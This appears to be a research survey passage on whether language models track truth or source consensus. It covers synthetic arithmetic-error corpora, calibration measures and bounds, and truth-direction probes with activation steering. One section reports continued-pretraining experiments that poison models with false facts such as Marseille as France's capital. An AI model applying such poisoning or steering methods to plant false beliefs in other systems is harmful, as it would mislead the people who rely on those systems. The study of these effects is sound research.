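The kind of error made a larger difference to the answers the models wrote. At 86 million parameters, models trained with scattered errors solved 52.8% of test problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with a false rule. Some of this gap would exist even if the models had no preference for truth. When errors are scattered, a correct solution with half the probability is more likely than any one of a dozen mistakes that share the other half.

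### Making the errors more common

Krestnikov then gave each problem more than one wrong solution. With one, two and four scattered errors per problem, the correct solution's share at 86 million parameters was 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%. Matching the training frequencies would give 50%, 33.3% and 20%. The models were sensitive to frequency but consistently gave the correct solution more probability than its frequency warranted.

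Being common helped a consistent false rule much more. When 60% of solutions followed the rule, the smallest models preferred its answer in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one possible wrong answer. For this kind of error, very small models, at least, usually adopt the answer that their training text gives most often.

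### Errors a model can learn to predict

Scattered errors allow more wrong answers to each problem than a single false rule does, and the model cannot predict which wrong answer will appear. To separate the effects of these two differences, Krestnikov scored the correct answer against the same set of about 17 or 18 possible mistakes while changing how mistakes were chosen for the corpus.

In one corpus, the choice was random. In another, each wrong product was off by one of ten fixed amounts, and the last digit of a number in the problem determined which amount, so a model could learn to predict the mistake. In a third, the choice depended on the sum of all the numbers in the problem, which is also a fixed procedure, but none of the models learned it. Krestnikov tested models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on new problems and included a corpus with a single false rule for comparison.

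| How the corpus picked each error | Correct answer's share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| By the sum of all the numbers, which no model learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| By a single false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| By the last digit of one number, which models could learn | 43.1–44.7% |

The correct answer had an advantage only when the model could not predict the error. It made little difference whether the errors were truly random or followed a rule too hard for the model to learn. This suggests that the same error could be unpredictable for a weak model but predictable for a stronger one.

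A share below 50% does not show that the models favored the false system. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer had about 43% of the probability. The reported averages imply that the mistake the digit selected had about 24%, with the rest spread over other mistakes. The models may have assigned less probability to the correct answer without adopting the false system. The corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have learned the arithmetic equally well.

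One exception to the pattern was a false rule that added a fixed number to the first product in a solution and left the rest of the working correct. This error was easy to predict, yet the correct solution's share was 62.6% at 3.5 million parameters and 55.6% at 86 million. Krestnikov has no established explanation. If the later steps included correct multiplications, the true rule would have been more common in the corpus than the false one, and frequency might explain the result.

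### The compression hypothesis

Krestnikov originally designed the experiments to test an explanation based on compression. A model that predicts text well can be used to compress it, so training rewards compact descriptions of the corpus. The model can store a rule once and apply it to many problems, but it has to memorise unrelated errors one at a time. On this account, the model should favour correct mathematics over scattered errors, and the advantage of correct mathematics over a false system should grow with the amount of information needed to describe that system.

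Krestnikov's measurements of the correct answer's share did not support the second prediction in two experiments that had seemed to confirm it. In the first, increasing the number of false rules from one to ten raised the pairwise score from 47.0% to 90.1% but lowered the correct solution's share from 47.9% to 38.7%. In the second, a false rule drew on a table of 1 to 64 constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when it was compared only with the mistake that appeared in the corpus, but fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when it was compared with every mistake the rule could produce.

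The apparent gains came from models spreading probability over more possible mistakes. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system, and now treats compression as a motivation for the work rather than a demonstrated mechanism. The learnable-digit result is compatible with the compression explanation, since a predictable error also takes fewer bits to store, but the experiment did not measure storage.

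### False names in Wikipedia

Krestnikov tried a similar contrast on 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In one corpus, a random name of the same type replaced each name. In the other, a fixed mapping changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Half the text in each corpus was unaltered. Krestnikov then tested the models, which had up to 86 million parameters, on pairs of original and altered versions of 2,000 new paragraphs.

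With random replacements, the models preferred the original in 69.5% to 71.5% of pairs. This result is not very informative, because a typical paragraph contained eight replaced names and had a huge number of possible false versions, so a frequency-matching model would prefer the original in nearly every pair. With consistent replacements, each paragraph had only one false version, and the models preferred the original in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs. So in natural text too, models can prefer a consistent falsehood about as often as the truth, at least when the two are equally common and the models are small.

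A fixed mapping, however, is unusually consistent for a falsehood. It changes every mention of France, so the altered paragraphs agree with one another. A common misconception usually changes one claim and leaves related claims alone, so it is more likely to conflict with them. In a variant of the mathematics experiment, Krestnikov added steps that checked the false rule's answers against another kind of problem. The correct solution then won 70.9% of pairs at 3.5 million parameters, up from 47.2%, and 60.5% at 86 million, up from 51.4%. These are only pairwise results, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

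### Formal style and trusted sources

Krestnikov's correct and wrong solutions were written in the same style. On the web, people who disagree often write differently and publish in different places, so a model can use these differences as well as the number of passages on each side.

In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of them in different styles. One set might give a person's birth date and employer in the style of a newspaper, and another might give different details in the style of a novel. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on equal numbers of both, then checked which details it assigned higher probability. The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel version 63.9% of the time and over the social media version 60.7% of the time. It also favoured well-spelled biographies over badly spelled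 ones 59.5% of the time.

Even when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, the model favoured the newspaper's details over the novel's 64.8% of the time, so these preferences did not come from the wording of the test. Larger Pythia models generally preferred newspapers over social media more strongly.

Li and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to favour formal text because it tends to agree with other text. They tested this by attributing conflicting biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers. For some people, they added neutral biographies and varied how many agreed with each group. For the other people, the model saw only one account from each group. When the neutral biographies supported both groups equally, the model showed almost no preference between them. As support for one group grew, the model increasingly favoured that group's accounts of the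 other people as well.

The model had seen the rival accounts equally often, so it was not just choosing the more frequent answer. It had learned something about the sources and applied it to new claims. The idea that models learn to tell truthful speakers from untruthful ones depends on a similar ability. But the model favored sources that had agreed with the majority, and nothing in the experiment made the majority right. If most sources repeat an error, correcting it could make the model less likely to adopt a source's other claims.

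A reliable source could still make up for this by agreeing with the majority on other subjects. For example, a model might give enough weight to an encyclopedia with the usual dates and capitals to adopt its statement that Genesis does not name the forbidden fruit. The experiments with equal numbers of rival accounts show that style and source can determine which account a model adopts. They did not test whether an encyclopedia could outweigh four times as many passages that mention an apple.

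### Falsehoods learned later

The order in which a model is trained on rival claims also matters. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, which had already learned many common facts. The new text consisted entirely of statements about 52 facts, in styles ranging from encyclopedia articles to social media posts. Some versions gave the true answer and some a plausible false one, such as Marseille for the capital of France.

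When 10% of the new statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. When half were false, they gave it 27% to 33% of the time, and when at least 90% were false, 55% to 64%. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% for the whole range from half false to all false, but the detailed results support it only for the upper end.)

Typically, another 25% to 35% of answers matched neither version. Among the rest, the false version made up roughly 7% to 14% when 10% of the statements were false, 36% to 51% when half were, and 73% to 98% when nearly all or all were. So the models' answers roughly followed the proportions in the new text rather than those in all their training text, since the original training text must have named Paris as the capital of France far more often than the new text named Marseille.

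When all the new statements were false, the models' preferences began to shift visibly after about 100,000 tokens. Preferences about concrete, well-known facts shifted more than those about specialised ones, so frequent repetition in the original training text did not prevent the shift.

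## Does good calibration show that a model tracks truth?

Researchers seldom know how often rival claims appear in a large model's training data, so they can rarely compare the model's probabilities with those frequencies. They can more easily test calibration, which compares the probabilities with an answer key. Base models often pass such tests. A model could pass because its probabilities follow the truth, or because it predicts what writers say and the writers are usually right about the questions in the test.

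### Measuring calibration

Let *c*(*x*) be the probability a model gives to its most probable answer to question *x*. This is the model's confidence. The model is perfectly confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if, for every value *t*,

P(the answer is correct | *c*(*x*) = *t*) = *t*

Few questions have exactly the same confidence, so researchers usually sort the answers into about ten bins and compute the expected calibration error:

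ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 600 answers with an average confidence of 90% and gets 85% of them right, and gives another 400 with an average confidence of 60% and gets 70% of them right. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

A low calibration error does not require much knowledge. A model that gives every option in a four-way choice a probability of 25% will be right a quarter of the time and have a calibration error of about zero. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the similar example of a weather forecaster who predicts the year's average chance of rain every day.

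Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to score, because the answer is a single letter and the model's probability for that letter is its confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found that large base models were well calibrated on a wide range of these questions, provided the prompt listed the options. Calibration generally improved with size, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. It got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, which suggests that the models were better at comparing answers than at judging each one alone.

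OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, and newer models also show a drop in calibration after tuning. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Measured over the probabilities of all four answer options, calibration error was 0.04 to 0.10 for the base versions and 0.11 to 0.42 for the tuned versions, which were prompted in their usual chat format. All six tuned versions were still more accurate than their base versions.

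### Free answers

A model answering freely can word the same answer in several ways, each with its own probability. Asked for the capital of France, it might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore added up the probabilities of all strings with the same meaning to get a single probability for each answer.

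The researchers estimated these totals by sampling. For each question, they gave the model five examples and drew 50 answers at its own probabilities. For factual questions, another language model shortened long answers and grouped those with the same meaning. For mathematics, the researchers could mostly compare the final numbers or expressions directly. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's semantic confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", semantic confidence is 70%, and the model counts as right if Paris is the reference answer.

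The study tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on four datasets. TriviaQA has trivia questions, and SimpleQA has factual questions chosen because they were hard for earlier GPT models. GSM8K has school-level word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 has mostly competition-level mathematics. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after step-by-step reasoning. These choices gave more than 650 combinations.

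Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer did well, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Many tuned models were overconfident. The results for three sizes of Qwen3 on OpenMathInstruct-2 are typical of the base models, and show how badly tuned ones can do. The figures are calibration errors, computed with a smoothed version of the ECE:

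| Version and style of answer | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, step by step | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Tuned, phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Tuned, sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Tuned, step by step | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

An error of 0.95 is only possible if a model is almost certain of its answers and gets at most about 5% of them right. That is a very poor score even for hard problems, so requiring an immediate short answer may have lowered the tuned models' accuracy for reasons unrelated to their knowledge of mathematics.

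The kind of tuning also affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and one tuned to predict example responses were both better calibrated than one that had also gone through preference training, which does not use the ordinary prediction loss. Some of the calibration lost in tuning may be easy to recover. Kadavath and colleagues found that flattening a tuned model's probabilities by one fixed amount largely restored its calibration on three tests.

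Base models that reasoned step by step were instead underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, their most common final answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples gave a different one.

### Why predicting text can produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues explain these results by asking what a miscalibrated model could gain from a small change. Suppose a model has 70% semantic confidence on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could multiply the probability of every string in its top answer group by 6/7, and that of every other string by 4/3, so that the totals become 60% and 40%. The relative probabilities of different wordings of the same answer stay as they were, so the only change in the loss comes from the totals:

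- before: −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696
- after: −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673

The change lowers the loss by about 0.023 per question. Training reduces loss, so the model should make this change if it is easy enough to learn.

A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to adjust its first token, before it has settled on a wording. This requires an estimate of how likely it is to end up with each answer. That should be feasible for a question about a capital city, but it is much harder for a problem that takes ten steps of reasoning, because the model usually can't predict its final answer before working through them. This would explain why step-by-step reasoning worsens calibration.

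To test the idea, the researchers trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. This training required the model's own answers but not the correct ones. Where the add-on predicted the distribution well, the model also tended to be well calibrated.

Only parts of this explanation have been proved. One theorem shows that, for any way of grouping the answers, a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss on that set. Another shows that a small circuit could make the adjustment token by token if it had the model's running estimate of how likely its top answer is. The adjustment is therefore simple to represent, but the theorem doesn't show that training will find it.

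The remaining step is to assume that base models have already made every adjustment that is easy for them to learn. Related theorems about simpler cases give this assumption some support, and it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor. But the model must have made these adjustments on each test set separately, as well as on the pretraining text as a whole. A model could have no easy adjustments left to make on average and still be overconfident on trivia and underconfident on arithmetic. Nakkiran and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable if each test set resembles a sizeable part of the pretraining text and the model can recognise which kind of question it is answering.

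In the theorems, the reference answers are the ones that follow the questions in the data, and they don't have to be true. A model could be perfectly calibrated against an answer key even if the key gave the apple as the fruit in Eden. In pretraining text, the reference answer is whatever the writer put next, so the explanation predicts calibration against what people write. This is calibration against the truth only on questions where the writers agree with a correct answer key.

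Nakkiran and colleagues limit their claim in a similar way. They expect that models could behave differently on TruthfulQA than on their four datasets, because its questions about misconceptions are not a fair sample of the training text. They note that poor calibration on TruthfulQA would be consistent with their theory.

### A calibrated model that believes every misconception

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, each with 80% confidence. It gets all 150 questions about common misconceptions wrong and 800 of the other 850 right.

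| Questions | Number | Right | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 150 | 0 | 0% | 80% |
| Others | 850 | 800 | 94% | 80% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 80% |

The overall calibration error is zero because the model is far too confident about misconceptions and not confident enough about everything else, and these errors cancel out. The average of the two groups' errors, weighted by group size, is 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.14, or about 0.24.

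In real models, overconfidence and underconfidence would have to cancel in a more complicated way than this. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in many models, on four datasets and across the range of confidence, and it would be surprising if the two balanced everywhere by chance. But a model could repeat a small group of misconceptions and still be well calibrated without such a coincidence. If 2% of the questions in a dataset concerned misconceptions and the model got them all wrong at 80% confidence, they would add at most 0.016 to the calibration error, which is within the range that counts as good.

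### What frequency matching would look like

Now suppose that the model matches frequencies, and that on each of 1,000 questions 80% of the relevant passages agree on an answer. The model's confidence in that answer is 80%. If the most common answer is always right, the model is underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.20. It would be calibrated only if the most common answer were wrong on 200 of the questions. Likewise, answers given by 60% of the passages would have to be right 60% of the time, and so on for other shares.

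A model that matches how often writers assert each answer would automatically be well calibrated if each reference answer came from a writer drawn at random from the relevant passages. An answer given by 80% of writers would then match the key 80% of the time. The theory in effect assumes this when it treats a test set as more training text. But people who write quizzes usually check their answers, so a frequency-matching model should look underconfident against a careful key on questions where writers in the training text disagree and the majority is right.

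Base models that answer directly show no general pattern of underconfidence. They would be underconfident if their confidence in an answer matched how often the training text gave it, and if writers often disagreed but the majority was nearly always right. The finding counts against these conditions holding together, but not against frequency matching alone, since writers may hardly disagree about most of these questions, such as who wrote a particular novel. A model is more likely to be unsure because the fact appeared too rarely in its training text for it to recall, which fits Kandpal and colleagues' results on rare facts. Its confidence would then reflect how reliably it can recall or work out what its sources say.

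Good calibration is a substantial ability that a table of word counts could not provide, but a model could have it by tracking the consensus of its sources. Such a model is also calibrated against the truth where the sources are right, but it will be confident and wrong where they share an error it has seen many times. The mathematics datasets don't settle whether a model tracks truth or consensus either. A model usually has to work out the answer to a new problem, since few passages state it. But most published solutions are correct, so a model that predicts solutions well would give the same answers as one that tracks mathematical truth.

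### Calibration on misconceptions alone

One solution is to measure calibration on questions where the popular answer is wrong. Kadavath and colleagues did this with the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and found that their large base models were well calibrated there too. Their calibration charts include the probability of every option, so a model that gave 80% to misconceptions and was always wrong would have looked clearly miscalibrated. They also found that larger models did not do worse, whereas Lin and colleagues had originally found that they did.

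This is the best evidence in the calibration literature against the idea that base models simply choose the popular answer, but it depends heavily on the format. The models saw all the options before choosing, whereas Lin and colleagues scored each answer separately without listing the alternatives. A list of lettered options looks like an exam, and the answers printed after exam questions are mostly right, so a model could do well by matching frequencies within exam-like text. Kadavath and colleagues also took any worked examples in their prompts from the same test, and examples from TruthfulQA would show the model that the popular answer tends to be wrong.

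A model can also be well calibrated without scoring well. For example, a model that splits its probability evenly between a misconception and its correction is calibrated if it is right half the time. Kadavath and colleagues describe their true-or-false questions as asking about "accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)", which is a fair description of most answer keys.

In other formats, base models can be poorly calibrated even on questions that were not written around misconceptions. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model, to choose between two answers, and gave it no worked examples. Its probabilities were reasonably calibrated on science exam questions but poorly calibrated on yes-or-no questions taken from web searches and on true and false statements written by crowdworkers. On the crowdworkers'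 statements, it was right 50.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. The researchers used only one prompt for each experiment and suspect that better ones exist.

Tuned models have been studied more. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stated much lower confidence on TruthfulQA than on ordinary factual questions. This suggests that the models were responding to something about the questions, though it could have been their trick-question style. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used large base models to correct the confidence of tuned ones, and its tests included free-form answers to TruthfulQA. But both studies were about getting better confidence estimates from tuned models, so neither shows how confident a base model is when it repeats a misconception.

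Models can also make confident errors on facts they can recall. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports cases in which Mistral, Gemma and Llama models gave a wrong answer with high certainty despite being able to answer correctly. The tuned versions were worse in this respect.

The missing experiment would apply Nakkiran and colleagues' method to base models, using new questions about misconceptions without listed options. Researchers would compare semantic confidence with accuracy on these questions, and separately on ordinary questions about the same subjects. If base models track truth, they should be calibrated on both sets. If they track the consensus of their sources, they should be calibrated on the ordinary questions but badly overconfident on the misconceptions.

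### Why calibrated models must hallucinate

Good calibration does not guarantee true output, even when the training text contains no errors. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model will generate certain kinds of false statements at a predictable rate. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts. It assumes that every statement of this kind in the training text is true, that each document contains at most one, and that far more of the possible statements are false than true. It also assumes that the training text gives no clue about which unseen statements are true.

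Their definition of calibration compares the model's probabilities with natural text, rather than with an answer key as in question answering. A model is calibrated if the statements that it generates with a probability of about *z* each make up, on average, a fraction *z* of the statements in natural text.

The argument relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the facts in a sample appeared only once, then roughly 20% of the facts in further text will be ones the sample did not contain. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for statements it has never seen. Since it can't tell which of them are true and nearly all are false, most of what it generates with that probability will be false. With at least 99% probability over the choice of training text,

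hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents and *M* is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by *n*. With a million documents and 200,000 facts that appear once, *M* is 0.2 and the last term is 0.007. If the model is perfectly calibrated and falsehoods are numerous enough, at least 19.3% of its statements of this kind will be false.

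This setting has no questions in it, and the model never has the option of declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to both in 2025. In their version, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of possible answers, and the training text gives either that answer or "I don't know". The bound becomes

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*w* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples, *s* is the fraction of them that are the only example to answer their question, *w* is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, *w* is 364. With 100 million examples and *s* = 0.2, a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. They argue that δ should be small after pretraining for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues give: if it were not, rescaling some of the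 model's probabilities would lower the loss.

A model can make these errors without being overconfident. If it has no information about someone's birthday, it could give each of 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%. Any date it then writes will almost certainly be wrong, yet its confidence is accurate. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never make these errors, but it would predict text poorly and so would not be calibrated in this sense. This statistical reason for errors also doesn't apply to facts that appear many times in the training data, or to arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule.

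A common misconception appears many times in the training text too, so neither theorem explains why a model would repeat it. Both theorems assume that the training text is free of errors, and Kalai and colleagues do not formally analyze errors copied from it.

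## Can truth be read from a model's internal activations?

Misconception tests and calibration measure a model's answers, while researchers use probes to examine its activations. Probes work very well on short statements of well-known facts. In large enough models, a probe trained only on comparisons between numbers can distinguish correct translations of Spanish words from incorrect ones more than 95% of the time. Researchers disagree about how general this ability is, because many probes fail when a sentence contains "not" or when checking it takes several steps.

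### How to build a probe

The researcher starts with hundreds or thousands of statements labelled true or false, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" and "The city of Baghdad is in China". The researcher runs the model on each statement and records the activations at one layer and one token. In Llama 3.1 8B these are 4,096 numbers, so each statement becomes a point in 4,096-dimensional space.

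Most researchers take activations from the last token, often the full stop, because these models process text from left to right and only the last token's activations can reflect the whole statement. The best layer is usually near the middle. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that accuracy peaked in the middle layers of every model it tested, and that linear probes did better than a small neural network.

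After subtracting the average of all the points, the researcher fits a classifier. A logistic probe computes

P(true) = σ(*w* · *x*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *x* is the centred activation and *w* is a list of weights, one for each dimension. Training adjusts *w* to maximise the probability of the labels. The trained *w* is a truth direction, and the farther a statement's activation lies along it, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

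Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, proposed a simpler method that needs no training. It takes the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average of the false ones, μ⁻:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Logistic regression and the difference of means can find different directions. Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Truth adds (1, 0) to a statement's position and falsehood adds (−1, 0), while some unrelated property adds (*f*, *f*), with *f* spread evenly between −2 and 2. The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the direction in which truth moves the points. But the first coordinate alone cannot separate the two classes, because a true statement can lie at (−1, −2) and a false one at (1, 2). Logistic regression instead finds the direction (1, −1), which separates them perfectly because the first coordinate minus the second is always 1 for true statements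 and −1 for false ones.

Marks and Tegmark correct for the unrelated property when they test on new statements from the same dataset. They do this by using σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹*x*), where Σ is the covariance of the points around their class averages. On other datasets they use θ alone, because the unrelated properties may vary differently there.

Testing a probe on other datasets matters because a probe with thousands of weights can easily find something that happens to correlate with truth in one set of similar sentences. If the probe also works on a different topic with different wording, it is less likely to be relying on a correlation specific to the first set.

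### A probe without labels

Labels come from people, who may share the errors a researcher wants to avoid. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore searches for a truth direction without labels. Its method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values.

For each yes-or-no question, the researchers write one version answered "Yes" and another answered "No", and record the model's activations for both. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word. They then train a linear probe that gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true. For each pair, the loss is

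[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero, because otherwise a probe could make the loss zero by always giving 0.5. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0.25. To answer the question, the researchers average *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻, which gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85 in the first example.

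Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which included film reviews, story endings and general yes-or-no questions. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on most of these datasets. For the other five, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic probes trained with labels. Most of the models had been tuned to some degree. For GPT-J, the only left-to-right base model, the method was right 61.7% of the time, the model's own answers 56.0% and the probes 78.1%.

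The method was also less affected by misleading text. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model tuned to answer questions, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The misleading prompts had little effect on the accuracy of most of the other models, so this is a single case of a probe staying accurate while the model's outputs got worse.

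Truth is not part of the loss, so any property that takes opposite values on the two versions can satisfy it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method assumes that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is gone, the most prominent remaining difference is the model's knowledge. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the direction means true. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one, which uses the labels once and raises a useless probe's score slightly above 50%.

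### From numbers to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether a model has one representation of truth that covers different subjects. They wrote sets of simple statements about facts the models were very likely to know. One set is about which countries cities are in, another is about what Spanish words mean, and two compare numbers between 51 and 99, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They made more sets by adding "not" or by joining two statements with "and" or "or", and they also tested on less tidy collections from earlier research. The models were LLaMA-2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The paper mentions no chat-tuned versions, so these were presumably base models.

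To choose where to probe, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labelled statements about cities, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced its activations, one token and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Replacing activations changed the answer in three places: over the city's name, over the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt. They interpreted the second group as representing whether the whole statement was true. The 70-billion-parameter model stored such information at the full stop for statements about cities but not for those about Spanish words.

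When Marks and Tegmark plotted activations from the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models along the two directions of greatest variation, the true and false statements within a set formed visibly separate clusters. Finding those directions doesn't require labeling statements as true or false, so for these simple statements truth, or something closely tied to it, accounts for much of the variation.

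How well the clusters from different sets of statements lined up depended on the size of the model. In the smallest model, statements about numbers grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the largest model, both sets separated in the same direction.

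In the two larger models, every type of probe trained on both kinds of comparison classified over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later checked how much of this the wording could explain by training a classifier on the words and phrases in the same statements, without any activations. This classifier got 49% of the translations right, about the same as guessing, while the published probes got 97% right on both larger models.

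A probe trained on "larger than" statements alone classified only 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly in the 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in the largest. The classifier that used only words scored 0%, presumably because it had learned that a statement is true when a big number comes first. The 13-billion-parameter probe seems to have learned something similar. Training on both comparisons removes this shortcut, because statements with the larger number first are then true only half the time.

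### Changing the model's verdict

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used what their probes found, Marks and Tegmark shifted its activations along each probe's direction and checked whether its answers changed. Each prompt contained two labelled translations, then a new one followed by "This statement is:". They scaled the direction so that adding it would move the probe's output for the average false statement to its output for the average true one. They added it to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones.

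They measured the average difference between the model's probabilities for "TRUE" and "FALSE". For false statements, the effect is

(difference after the change − difference before) / (difference for true statements − difference for false ones)

Suppose the difference is −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones. If the intervention raises the difference for false statements to 0.56, the effect is 1.36/1.6 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means that the intervention makes the model label false statements true as confidently as it does true statements.

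| Probe and training statements | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, cities with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic, cities with negations | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Method of Burns and colleagues, cities with negations | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means, both number comparisons | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
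| Logistic, both number comparisons | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Difference of means, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The probes trained on true and false statements classified the translations about equally well, but their effects on the 13-billion-parameter model ranged from 0.07 to 0.97. A probe's high accuracy therefore does not show that the model relies on the direction the probe found. The difference of means usually had the larger effect, as the two-coordinate example suggests.

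The last row is a reason to interpret these effects cautiously. Its direction came from text that makes no factual claims and differs only in how probable the final word is, yet it still shifted the model's verdicts. Truth and probability are closely correlated in the set of translations, so an intervention on one could easily affect the other. The model's task in this experiment was to label statements as true or false. The results are good evidence that the model uses such directions for that task, but the experiment did not test whether they affect what the model writes when it continues a text.

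### Why "not" causes trouble

Early probes often failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on sentences such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany" did not work on sentences such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". One possible reason is that the probes detect whether Berlin and Germany are associated, and so would accept both sentences although only one is true.

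Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions instead of one. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Leaving out everything unrelated to truth, the account says that an activation is roughly

*x* = *t* *G* + *t* *s* *P*

*G* is a general truth direction, and *P* is a direction whose meaning reverses when the statement contains "not". True and false affirmative statements therefore separate along *G* + *P*, and negated ones along *G* − *P*. Researchers can recover *G* and *P* by computing the difference of means separately for affirmative and negated statements. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) explains that adding the two differences gives *G* and subtracting the second from the first gives *P*.

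This also predicts how a probe trained only on affirmative statements will fail. Its direction is *G* + *P*, so on negated statements the gap between its scores for true and false is

2(*G* + *P*) · (*G* − *P*) = 2(|*G*|² − |*P*|²)

The probe correctly separates true negations from false ones if *G* is longer than *P*, but can't separate them if *G* and *P* are equally long. If *P* is longer, the probe classifies true negations as false and false ones as true.

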